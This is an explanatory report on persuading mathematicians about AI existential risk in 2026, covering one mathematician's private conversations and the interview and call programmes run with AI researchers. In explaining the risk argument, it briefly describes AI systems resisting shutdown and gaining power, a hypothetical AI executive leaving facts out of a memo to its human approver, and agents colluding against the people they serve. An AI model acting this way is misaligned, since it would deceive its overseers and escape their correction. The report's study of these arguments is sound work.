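# Persuading Mathematicians About AI Existential Risk: Private Conversation Compared with Public Writing

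## Why mathematicians became an audience for warnings about AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree sharply about how large the risk is and whether it exists. Those who take it seriously often try to convince others by broadcasting, making their case to many people at once in essays, books, talks, open letters or interviews. A recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The alternative is private persuasion, trying to change one person's mind in a conversation with no wider audience. Academic mathematicians became a target of both in 2026, and in July one of them reported having privately persuaded about twenty acquaintances to take the risk seriously.

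### The argument and the number

The usual argument starts with orthogonality, the claim that a capable system can have almost any goal, because skill at achieving goals does not determine which goals are worth pursuing. The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a capable system reasons to gain power and resist shutdown, because money, computing power and influence help it reach whatever goal it has, and it can't reach any goal once it is switched off. The third claim is that nobody knows how to set a system's goals reliably. Developers create an AI model by training it, and according to *the simple case for ai catastrophe in four steps* (2026), they can neither specify what such a system will want nor verify what it will do.

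Not everyone who worries about AI relies on that argument. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so dismiss the whole risk, which Nielsen considers a mistake. Nielsen is concerned about the power that such systems would confer and how much easier they would make it to build dangerous technologies. The mathematician Lionel Levine describes a slower process that does not require any machine to rebel. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) argues that firms that delegate decisions to systems they do not understand outcompete firms that hold back. Companies, states and armies stay roughly in line with human interests because people staff them, so as AI agents take over those jobs, the institutions may drift away from what people value.

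A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to calculate it, and people differ over what counts as doom and by what date, so two mathematicians who both answer "10 per cent" may have different events in mind. The estimate is still useful for studying persuasion because a person can give one before and after a conversation. Small values matter too, since even a 5 per cent chance of extinction is very high.

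### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old claim about arrangements of dots on an infinite sheet of paper. Many mathematicians consider this the first major AI-generated breakthrough in their field, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. The model used a technique from algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. Within about a week, human mathematicians had used the same ideas to settle a separate question, the sum-product problem, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel recorded at the mathematicians' world congress in July. He hoped for a golden age in which people learn from what the machines find.

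The pace picked up at the start of August, when OpenAI released ten results at once. One was a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structures approximate well. Whether such groups exist had been an open question since 1999. The ten results together cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the company's rates. That detail stood out to tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, who began an angry essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, on the day of the news. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed on 8 September. The proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, with the speed of the fluid becoming infinite. Some ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives its length as 166 pages plus 616,000 lines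 of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and adds that, as far as anyone had said publicly by then, no human had read it through. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and also raised questions of authorship and credit.

Between those two announcements, about forty mathematicians spent a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco discussing what would be left for people to do once AI is "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. The phrase came from a co-organiser, Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced on receiving a Fields Medal in July that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk titled "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep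 human experts, and human expertise disappears. Litt thought this unlikely but wanted the profession to act. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post about other futures that came up. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like experimental physics, with AI models in the role of particle accelerators. Mathematicians might also work like museum curators, choosing from what the machines discover. Another idea was that perhaps they should switch to AI safety.

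Some observers thought the alarm was premature. A few weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof appeared, the commentary *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

### Two fears with one name

Mathematicians often use the word "existential" when writing about AI, but they usually aren't referring to extinction. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write of "existential risks to the livelihoods" of skilled people whom AI appears to replace. An essay by tasmin calls AI models "an existential threat to the mathematical community", meaning that students will stop learning to prove things, talented people will leave, and human understanding of the subject will shrink. The essay mentions catastrophic risks in half a sentence.

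The profession's main collective statement has the same focus. A working group of sixteen, mostly mathematicians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. They list five threats:

- plausible but faulty proofs that overload reviewers;
- models that use published work without crediting it;
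- incentives that favour whatever problems AI can handle;
- results that companies announce by press release, before any proper evaluation;
- a loss of the discipline's freedom to choose its own questions.

The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for correctness, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It also mentions warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, but not human extinction. Its *Signatories* page has listed 4,443 names, so its support extends beyond a few activists.

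Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it and invited others to sign. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they complained of a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. They meant that companies want solved problems as proof of what their models can do, while mathematicians want the understanding that usually comes with solving them. This differs from misalignment in AI safety, which means that an AI system pursues something people did not intend. The medallists also connected the dispute to "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society. That phrase could include the control of AI systems, though the professions they had in mind were scientific and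 creative ones.

Optimistic mathematicians also discuss what AI means for their profession. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) urges mathematicians to "own" the technology rather than fight it, and expresses hope about what it could do for the great open conjectures. When asked at the July congress what mathematicians worry about but do not say aloud, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said he feared for younger mathematicians and, above all, that politicians would use AI as a pretext for cutting graduate programmes and science funding.

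Few mathematicians discuss extinction in public. The mathematician who reported the twenty conversations in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* knew of only one other academic mathematician who wrote about it, and described colleagues' dread as "mostly in the 'lose our jobs' sense". By September, Levine could refer readers to an exposition of existential risk that Xiaoyu He had written for mathematicians. Public silence is poor evidence of private opinion. A mathematician may say nothing because the argument seems wrong, because it has never come up, or because it seems embarrassing to raise at a conference.

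Mathematicians' fear for their careers is independent of the fear that AI threatens humanity. AI could end mathematics as a career without endangering humanity, and better rules on citation and disclosure would do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. But the events of 2026 do support one part of the case for existential risk. It is now harder to argue that AI will never do serious intellectual work, and mathematicians know this at first hand. The events don't show whether such systems would have dangerous goals or whether anyone could correct them, and a theorem about fluid flow is no evidence either way. So a mathematician who is frightened about work has accepted perhaps a third of the argument, and a persuader who mistakes that fear for agreement will overestimate how many mathematicians are convinced.

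### Why persuaders want mathematicians

The most pressing reason is that frontier labs are hiring mathematicians, some of them senior. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* working group says they attract mathematicians with good pay, computing resources and interesting problems, at a time when universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure. According to *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, people who have led research groups for decades are leaving for OpenAI without having thought about extinction "for five minutes".

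Work on pure mathematics concerns people worried about dangerous AI because labs use mathematics to train their models. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a lab can set a model vast numbers of problems and reward it for each correct proof with almost no human labour. The Leiden working group says this strategy also assumes that skill at proving theorems carries over to reasoning in general. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who attended the August meeting, thinks some companies chose mathematics because it stands in for almost any activity that takes intelligence. If skill at proving theorems does carry over, a mathematician who helps a model prove them is doing capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.

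Senior mathematicians also influence whom departments hire and what students think is worth doing. tasmin argues that AI companies need mathematicians to check their proofs and lend their products prestige. Mathematicians who refuse to help therefore have some leverage, at least while the companies need human experts to vouch for results.

Another reason was the hope that mathematicians could help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Levine wrote an open invitation to the profession with this aim, arranged by field so that logicians, probabilists, algebraists and analysts can each find their own problems. Its first example, which is typical of the appeal, involves two programs that can read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating.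 A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots playing each other seem stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the two FairBots will cooperate. Suppose a formal system can prove the sentence "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove *S* itself. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *S* exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true, and the system can verify this by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove *S*, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it. Levine thinks such results could be useful as AI agents begin to deal with one another,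 but also sees a hazard, since agents that can predict each other this reliably could collude against the people they work for.

This is attractive mathematics, but it is far from a method for making present-day AI models safe, because nobody can deduce such a model's behaviour from its code in the way the theorem requires. Earlier attempts are also a reason for caution. One commenter on *mathematicians are feeling the doom* recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, presented alignment as a mathematical problem around 2012 to 2014 and later mostly gave up on completing its technical programme in time. Another commenter thought many of the open problems were either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on.

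### Three different things to want from a conversation

A persuader may want a mathematician to change a belief, to stay out of capabilities research, or to take up alignment research. A mathematician may well do one of these without the others.

Belief is the easiest outcome to observe, since the persuader can ask for a p(doom). It may also matter least, because a colleague can move from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after one conversation and keep working on the same theorem.

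Dissuasion tries to change what mathematicians decide to do, which need not depend on whether they believe AI is an existential risk. tasmin tells mathematicians not to work for AI companies, paid or unpaid, and argues for this almost entirely by citing harm to mathematics. A mathematician can follow that advice, and so do what someone worried about extinction would want, without believing that AI could cause extinction. Other mathematicians come to believe the danger is real and join a frontier lab to reduce it. It is also hard to measure how often dissuasion succeeds, because a persuader who hears that a colleague turned down a job at OpenAI cannot easily tell whether the colleague would otherwise have taken it.

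Recruitment is the most demanding goal, because the mathematician has to accept the argument, find a problem that is both tractable and relevant, and usually find someone to pay for the work. *mathematicians are feeling the doom* calls it a "stretch goal" and calls talking people out of lab jobs the "low-hanging fruit". Recruitment is also the only goal whose success could do harm by the persuader's own standards. Nielsen argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards the dangerous capabilities.

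## One mathematician's report of persuading about twenty colleagues

The report appeared in July 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have debated the dangers of AI for many years. An academic mathematician had argued there, in a post titled *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, that many more mathematicians would soon leave for frontier labs and that anyone who wanted them to consider another course had to speak up now. One reader asked why the author was telling LessWrong this instead of mathematicians, and what went wrong when the author tried the obvious approach. The author replied with a comment of a few paragraphs that mentioned persuading about twenty colleagues. That comment and a handful of other replies contain nearly everything the author disclosed about the method.

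### What the author did

When AI risk comes up, the author states their own view and points the other person to IABIED. The author thinks this has "largely been successful" in moving about 20 people to a p(doom) above 5 per cent. All of them already had a personal relationship with the author. They seem to have included both students and colleagues, though the author doesn't say how many of each.

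In a later reply, the author describes trying to show people "unconditional positive regard" in these conversations, a psychotherapy term for accepting someone whatever they say, and claims only an amateur's skill at it. The author finds that the conversations mostly go well when trust already exists.

When the author tried to explain IABIED to colleagues in 2025, they stared in disbelief. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked "So what should I do now?" The author had no good answer and gave that as part of the reason for posting. The book came out in September 2025, so the two sets of conversations were probably less than a year apart.

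When the colleagues asked what to do now, after hearing an argument about extinction, they may have been thinking about their careers. The author reports that mathematicians' dread was mostly about losing their jobs, and that many were "flailing" over whether their life's work still mattered. AI had so dominated the research group's conversations on Discord, a chat service, that the author confined the subject to its own channel.

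One commenter thought the missing answer was a serious obstacle, because people find it hard to admit that a problem is real when they see no way to engage with it, and advised offering mathematicians a positive picture of what to do. The author replied that a purely negative request was simple enough: "we aren't ready for the machine god, don't help them build it faster". It also came up in the exchange that mathematicians in particular might resist this request, because they may not be used to the idea that well-meant work can do damage. In mathematics, a person can usually make some progress on a problem and can hardly make it worse.

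### Why the author did not go further

The author saw the next step as talking to ten times as many people, most of them acquaintances, and writing publicly for mathematicians. Both seemed more demanding, riskier and less effective than what the author had done so far. The author had not ruled them out, but first wanted to "sit down with my aversions for a while".

In these conversations, the author sometimes has to be forceful, even "activist", to stop people changing the subject to something more comfortable, such as whether the latest AI proof is any good or what will happen to graduate admissions. A friend will usually tolerate being brought back to the subject of extinction once or twice, but an acquaintance from a conference may not, and the reader of an essay can stop reading.

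The author also suspects that the conversations work only because of existing rapport. If so, the method can reach only so many people, since nobody has close relationships with two hundred mathematicians. Two hundred conversations of an hour or two each would also take five to ten working weeks, which a mathematician with teaching and research to do would have to spread over a year or more.

The author doesn't say what the risks are, but the most likely one is to reputation. If a mathematician presses near-strangers about the end of the world, people may start to avoid the subject or the mathematician, which could harm the private conversations too. The author remarked that it would have been easier if one mathematician in twenty were already convinced and the author could just spread the word that talking privately works.

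These are predictions, as the author describes no failed essay and no failed attempt to persuade a stranger. All the successes involved people the author knew well, so they can't show what would happen without rapport. The author acknowledges this by writing "plausibly."

The author had Jacob Tsimerman in mind for the public role. Tsimerman was the only other academic mathematician the author knew of who wrote about doom, and was already addressing the public, though less forcefully than the author imagined doing it. The day after announcing the move to OpenAI, Tsimerman spoke of using the publicity to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Tsimerman was therefore recruiting people into AI safety, while the author mainly wanted to keep mathematicians out of frontier labs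 like the one Tsimerman had just joined.

More mathematicians were speaking publicly about AI risk than the author realised. In the same comment thread, Lionel Levine announced a collection of open problems meant to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had written almost a year earlier about the risks that AI companies take. An FAQ on AI safety for mathematicians has since appeared. But an academic who follows the subject closely could name only one such colleague, which suggests few mathematicians came across this writing.

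### A book, a review and an experiment nobody ran

Another commenter suggested asking mathematicians to read IABIED, and guessed that the author had already tried. The author answered that telling people to read a book fails unless it comes with a lengthy introduction or "some unusual social leverage". Online articles had worked better, and the author's usual choice had become the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the book, although it was still too long for many people and left out a lot of context.

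The author describes pointing people to the book as half of the method, but elsewhere calls the same recommendation useless without special circumstances. Both can be true, because a trusted colleague or supervisor has the leverage to get someone to read a book. It's also possible that few of the twenty colleagues read it, and that the conversation or the review persuaded them. The author doesn't say who read what, or when the switch to the review took place.

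For a first introduction, the author wanted the shortest possible piece that explained orthogonality and instrumental convergence and answered a few of the odd objections people first think of. A commenter proposed the introductory articles on the website AISafety.info. The author found them more measured and comprehensive than Alexander's review, but less fun to read, and expected to keep using the review. The commenter had assumed that mathematicians would prefer the more measured articles, but neither of them had any data on this.

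Another commenter, who had written their own introduction, suggested that the author test it against Alexander's review by choosing at random which of the two to send each person. The commenter had tried to avoid faults they saw in other introductions, such as needless detail, complicated analogies and rebuttals of objections that only insiders would raise. They thought their introduction was probably better, but said they had little confidence in this and had reasons to promote it whatever its merits. The thread shows no reply to the suggestion.

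Randomising matters here because a persuader who chooses freely will tend to give each person the text that seems to suit them. If the review then did better, nobody could tell whether it was the better text or had gone to more receptive readers. Even with randomising, the experiment would have been too small to settle much. With ten people for each text, a result of eight convinced against four could easily be luck. The experiment also could not have shown whether the conversation made any difference, because everyone would have had it.

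### How good the evidence is

The author was present at the conversations, knows the people, and had no obvious reason to inflate the number. The author gave it in answer to a question, while commenting on the limits of the method, and the word "largely" implies that some attempts failed. It is reasonable to believe that around twenty mathematicians and students told a colleague, in one way or another, that they put the chance of catastrophe above one in twenty. That counts against the idea that mathematicians as a group find the subject too silly to discuss. It is much harder to tell how much the conversations contributed to those estimates.

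The author doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the report doesn't show how effective the method is. It would be highly effective if twenty of twenty-five attempts succeeded, but slow if persuading twenty people took two hundred attempts.

The author also doesn't report what figures the colleagues would have given before the conversations. If the author raised the subject with forty people, and half of them would already have named a figure above 5 per cent, then twenty people would be above 5 per cent without anyone having changed their mind. The author says the conversations caused people to "arrive at" their figures, and may well have watched it happen, but a persuader's memory of what a friend used to think is not a measurement. It is also unclear whether all twenty named a number, since the author may have inferred some of the figures from the way people talked.

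How far a person has to move to reach a 5 per cent threshold depends on where they start. Someone who starts at 1 per cent has to raise their odds about fivefold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19. Someone who starts at one in a thousand has to raise them more than fiftyfold, while someone at 4 per cent barely has to move. Each of them would count as one success. A colleague who went from 6 per cent to 40 per cent would not count, even though their odds rose about tenfold.

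EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists two large surveys of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent, so the figure is unremarkable among people who work on AI. It is still a large risk when deciding whether to act. Häggström asks the reader to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A mathematician who sincerely believes in a 5 per cent chance of extinction therefore has grounds to object strongly to what AI companies are doing. But a person can also say "maybe 5 per cent" in the way people say "you never know", and a count of figures does not distinguish that from sincere belief.

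### Politeness, and who brings the subject up

People sometimes agree with a friend because disagreeing is tiresome. The features that the author thinks make the conversations work are also the most likely to produce this kind of agreement. Rapport gives the listener a relationship to protect. Forcefulness makes the conversation uncomfortable, and conceding a small probability is a quick way to end it. Students have a further reason to agree, since they may depend on the author for a thesis, a reference or a job. Mathematicians are not known for accepting arguments they think are wrong just to be polite, so this probably doesn't explain all twenty cases. The author can't know how many it does explain, because the listeners gave their answers only to the author, whom they might have wanted to please.

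The sample is also likely to be self-selected, because the author speaks up when the subject comes up, and it comes up more often with people who are already uneasy about AI. Michael Harris, a number theorist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, describes a similar case in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*. Students and senior colleagues came up to Harris at a conference to say that they read the newsletter, and several added that they agreed with everything in it. Harris takes this as a sign that the newsletter's views match those of most mathematicians, at least in that area of mathematics. But readers who thought it was nonsense had little reason to approach Harris and say so.

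The same problem affects the author's picture of the whole profession. When a reader asked where the impression of widespread doom came from, the author answered, "Almost exclusively conversations with other mathematicians." Harris's impression in *Knowledge Collapse* is the opposite, that the vast majority of mathematicians are carrying on as usual, oblivious to any coming boom or doom. Each is presumably describing the people they meet. Commenters on the LessWrong post also disputed other parts of the picture. One objected to the claim that amateurs were getting career-making theorems out of AI models, saying that the big breakthroughs so far had come from strong professionals who knew which results to ask for.

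### The news may have done the persuading

Strangely, the conversations went much better in 2026 than in 2025, though the same author was recommending the same book and had presumably known many of these colleagues for years. If rapport were enough to persuade them, it should have worked in 2025. Practice may have improved the author's delivery, but the most obvious change is that AI had become good at mathematics.

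Opinion in the profession was shifting fast even among people who had never met the author. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by then mathematicians' shock at the power of AI had given way to something closer to wonder. The Cambridge statistician Po-Ling Loh wrote in a column for fellow statisticians that only three months earlier people had still been debating whether ChatGPT could handle research-level problems. Loh now considered the damage to the profession "irrefutable". *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 21 July that AI had solved another century-old problem. Someone who had read about these events but never spoken to the author would also have had reason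 to raise their p(doom).

Still, the news alone does not seem to lead mathematicians to worry about extinction. The anger in tasmin's essay is about the future of mathematics, and Loh's alarm is about a scientific profession. If most frightened mathematicians worry only about their profession, the author's acquaintances must have heard the argument about extinction elsewhere, plausibly from a trusted colleague who kept bringing the discussion back to it. The news may have made them willing to listen to that argument when the colleague presented it. This explanation fits the reported facts better than either the news or the conversation alone, although it is a guess based on one person's recollections. It would also mean that the method's success in 2025 is a poor guide to its success in 2026, and that the 2026 figure may be out of date by 2027.

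### What a better record would contain

The easiest improvement would be for the author to list in advance everyone they intended to talk to. They could then report the outcome of every conversation, including those that changed nobody's mind. Each person would give a p(doom) before and after the talk, answering the same question about a specified event and date. Someone other than the author would collect the answers anonymously, to reduce the pressure to please a friend, and would separate students' answers from colleagues'. Asking again six months later would show whether any change had lasted. The report would also include what each person had read and whether they had turned down a job, taken one or raised the subject with anyone else.

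None of that would separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the news. For that the author would need a comparison group, which a waiting list would provide. The author could choose twenty of forty acquaintances at random to talk to this term, leave the others until next term, and ask all forty for their estimate of the risk at the end of the first term. Both groups would have seen the same news, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. If fifteen of the twenty who had the conversation were above 5 per cent, against five of those still waiting, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred tries. If the numbers were eleven and eight, chance could easily explain the difference. The main technical weakness is that those who had the conversation might pass the argument on to those still waiting, and the gap would then understate the conversation's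 effect.

An experiment like this could also undermine the method it was testing. A colleague who learned that a heartfelt talk about the future of humanity had been scheduled at random for an experiment might reasonably feel used, and the author's method depends on people not feeling that. The author could avoid most of this awkwardness with a simpler test: write down the next ten names beforehand, ask each person for a number at the start of the conversation and again some months later, and publish all ten results.

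## Interviews and calls with AI researchers

Nobody has counted how many mathematicians change their minds after a private conversation about existential risk. The closest records come from people who talked to AI researchers. Two of these records include the total number of conversations and some follow-up months later, both of which are missing from the story of the twenty colleagues. In both records, the person making the argument was a stranger to almost everyone they spoke to, so most of the conversations should have failed if private persuasion depends on friendship.

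AI researchers are an imperfect stand-in for mathematicians. They can check a claim about how models learn against their own experience, while most mathematicians have to rely on someone else's word. They also have more to lose by agreeing, because the argument implies that their own field is dangerous. A mathematician who never meant to work for a frontier lab gives up nothing by deciding not to. However, it is easier to suggest something an AI researcher can do about the risk. Unlike most topologists, someone who studies what goes on inside neural networks can move into safety research without really changing subject.

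### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. ChatGPT came out about nine months later, so the answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers think today. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations.

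Only the invitations were random. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the people invited replied, and that this skewed the sample towards "friendly, sociable people" who liked discussing their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. Gates paid them, and doubts that the more senior researchers would have taken part otherwise. The topics in the invitation were the benefits and risks of AI and what people would like their colleagues to believe, with no mention of AI safety, so the people who accepted had not volunteered for a talk about catastrophe. The mathematician's twenty colleagues, by contrast, may already have been uneasy about AI.

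Gates had little standing in the field. Stanford's profile *Vael Gates* describes a doctorate in neuroscience, completed in 2021, on computer models of how people think. In one transcript, Gates suggests that developers could train a language model on a single person's writing. The researcher asks whether Gates has any idea how much text that would take, but the conversation continues.

The interviews were video calls of 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked when AI might be able to do every job that people now do, including running a company, then made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second applied instrumental convergence to being switched off. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive that needs a human to approve its plans based on a one-page memo. If the AI notices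 that some of its plans fail because people stop them, it can do better by leaving the awkward facts out of the memo, even if it has no survival instinct.

Fifty-five of the 97 called the first argument valid at some point, and the same number called the second valid. These counts include anyone who ever said "valid", even if they also said the opposite. Fifty-one people called the second argument invalid at some point, but only 36 of those who answered never called it valid, so at least 15 said both. It is natural to do this when thinking aloud about an unfamiliar idea, but it makes "valid" a weaker result than agreement, and weaker still compared with a p(doom) above 5 per cent, which was not among the main questions.

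Those who rejected the arguments mostly thought that designers would avoid giving a system such goals, that people would supervise it, or that ordinary progress would solve the problem. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI.

Whether researchers close to mathematics appear more sceptical than the other interviewees depends on how they are classified. Of the sixteen who listed mathematics or theory as an interest on their websites or Google Scholar profiles, 56 per cent never called the first argument valid, compared with 42 per cent of everyone who answered. When interviewees are instead sorted by how they described their own field when Gates asked, sixteen count as theorists and the figure drops to 44 per cent. With groups this small, moving two or three people between categories is enough to remove the difference.

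### What the interviews changed

Gates recorded four possible effects of the interviews, two during the conversation and two by email. The email went out on 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, to 86 of the 97 researchers. One of its purposes was to ask permission to publish their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. Eighty-two people replied (95 per cent).

| Effect | Number reporting it | Number who were asked or replied | Share of those | Share of all 97 |
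|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something, as stated in the interview | 24 | 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 | 55 | 24% | 13% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs, by email | 42 | 82 | 51% | 43% |
| New action at work, by email | 12 | 82 | 15% | 12% |

The first two percentages of those asked are too high because Gates tended not to ask the people most likely to say no. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they plainly hadn't, especially if they seemed frustrated. Gates also asked this question explicitly only in later interviews. Gates tended not to ask about alignment research when someone thought that human-level AI would never arrive or that the arguments were wrong. The last column counts everyone without an answer as a no, so it gives the lowest figure consistent with the data.

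The email results don't have this problem, and 51 per cent is a high figure for one conversation with a stranger. But the question was only whether the interview had "a lasting effect on your beliefs". It did not specify which beliefs or how they had changed, so a researcher who came away surer that Gates was wrong could truthfully answer yes. The 51 per cent is therefore not the share who came to believe in existential risk. About 60 per cent of those who had not called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 45 per cent of those who had. Gates's interviews evidently gave many people something to think about without persuading them.

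Politeness is less of a worry here than with the twenty colleagues. The AI researchers were answering a yes-or-no email from a near-stranger, half a year after being paid, and had no friendship or thesis to protect. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants had to judge for themselves whether the interview or something else had changed their views.

Surprisingly, the 12 people who reported a new action at work had all either said no to alignment research during the interview or given no answer on it. Some interviewees' comments suggest that such actions concerned projects or decisions, though Gates found it hard to know what people had counted. Of the 13 who had sounded interested in alignment research, 11 answered the question about new actions, and none reported one. That could be luck, since if everyone had the same 15 per cent chance of acting, a group of 11 would produce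 no action about one time in six. Even so, a persuader learns very little about what a colleague will do from hearing that they "might be interested".

The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind. Those who did were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Of 19 who said they had not changed their mind, seven still reported a lasting effect, but none reported a new action. Gates also looked at age, type of employer, expected date of human-level AI and sympathy for the arguments, and concluded that these don't predict whom a conversation will affect. The mathematician could easily copy this part of the study by asking each colleague at the end whether they had changed their mind about anything.

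These rates could be higher or lower for mathematicians in 2026. In 2022, 22 per cent of interviewees thought humanity would never build AI that could do every human job, most often because they couldn't see it coming from the progress so far, and they rarely accepted the arguments about danger. Few mathematicians can be so confident after the results of 2026, which should make them easier to persuade than Gates's interviewees were. But almost all of the 12 interviewees who took a new action had never heard of AI alignment before, and novelty may have been part of the effect. The arguments are less likely to be new to a mathematician who has read about AI every week for a year.

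### Arkose and its 311 calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit organisation that held similar conversations with the stated aim of moving people into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of participants had only one. The caller outlined existential and catastrophic risks, described safety research close to the person's own work, and discussed jobs and grants that might suit them. Arkose also kept a list of 41 experts to whom it could introduce participants. After their calls, 114 participants had set themselves goals for Arkose to check on later.

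Arkose emailed 200 to 500 researchers a week to invite them to calls, and 2.3 per cent responded. Those emails produced 179 of the calls, so at that rate Arkose must have sent at least 7,800. The response rate was 2.9 per cent under Gates and fell to 1.7 per cent after Victoria Brook took over in mid-2024. Arkose blamed the fall on the time difference between Britain and the United States and on having written to the most promising people first. The second problem would affect anyone who contacts the most promising people first, including a mathematician who starts with close friends.

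After the calls, Arkose judged that 46 per cent of the people it had found by email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and that another 25 per cent had heard only vague arguments. The remaining calls came through referrals and applications, mostly from people who knew more about the subject. Some came from programmes that train or advise people who want to work on AI safety.

Arkose's headline result was that 78 per cent of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That figure covers only the 52 per cent who filled in a feedback form straight after the call, or about 162 of 311 people. About 126 people, or 41 per cent of all participants, are therefore known to have said that the call accelerated their involvement. The share would be 88 per cent if everyone who didn't respond would have said the same. The true figure is probably nearer 41 per cent, since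 people who found a call pointless have little reason to fill in a form about it.

In an update after 161 calls, Arkose broke down how much the 86 people who had replied expected the call to accelerate their involvement. About 62 per cent expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 14 per cent expected to do so between three and twelve months sooner, and three people (3.5 per cent) reported a significant change of direction. In total, 15 people, or 9 per cent of those called, reported a gain of more than three months. They were also predicting their own behaviour minutes after an encouraging talk with someone who hoped they would act. Acceleration only describes people who might have got involved anyway, so it fits a graduate of a safety programme better than a professor who has just heard of the subject.

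Arkose also sent a form six months after each call. The replies should be better evidence because they cover what people had done since. An appeal for funding, written after 223 calls, gives results from 12 replies. Five of the 12 people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These changes are larger than those most of Gates's interviewees reported. But people who had acted on the call had the most to write about, so the 12 replies probably overstate the calls' usual effect. In a comment after it closed, Arkose cited privacy as its reason for not publishing individual successes.

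Feedback reported in the appeal suggests that the calls' success did not depend on Gates's skill as a talker. Of those who gave feedback, 79 per cent reported an acceleration after a call with Gates, and 76 per cent after a call with Brook, whose background was in medicine and neuroscience. Only 38 people rated Brook's calls, so the true difference could be larger.

Arkose forecast a cost of about $1,000 a call for the year ahead, or roughly $2,400 for each person known to have reported an acceleration. The figure rises to about $11,000 if only gains of more than three months count. A grant of $683,000 that Arkose expected to last until May or June 2025 suggests that the calls up to then had cost more, perhaps $2,000 each, although the grant also paid for setting up the organisation and its website. A mathematician who talks to colleagues over lunch has almost none of these costs.

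Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the main funders of this kind of work, and several had said it was close to their standard. Most gave little or no explanation for refusing. Arkose guessed that they feared a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off AI safety for good. It had kept examples of people who found its calls actively unhelpful, though it thought such cases were rare. It is hard to infer much about the method from unexplained refusals, except that professional funders did not think the results were obviously worth the money.

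### A doctoral student's conversations

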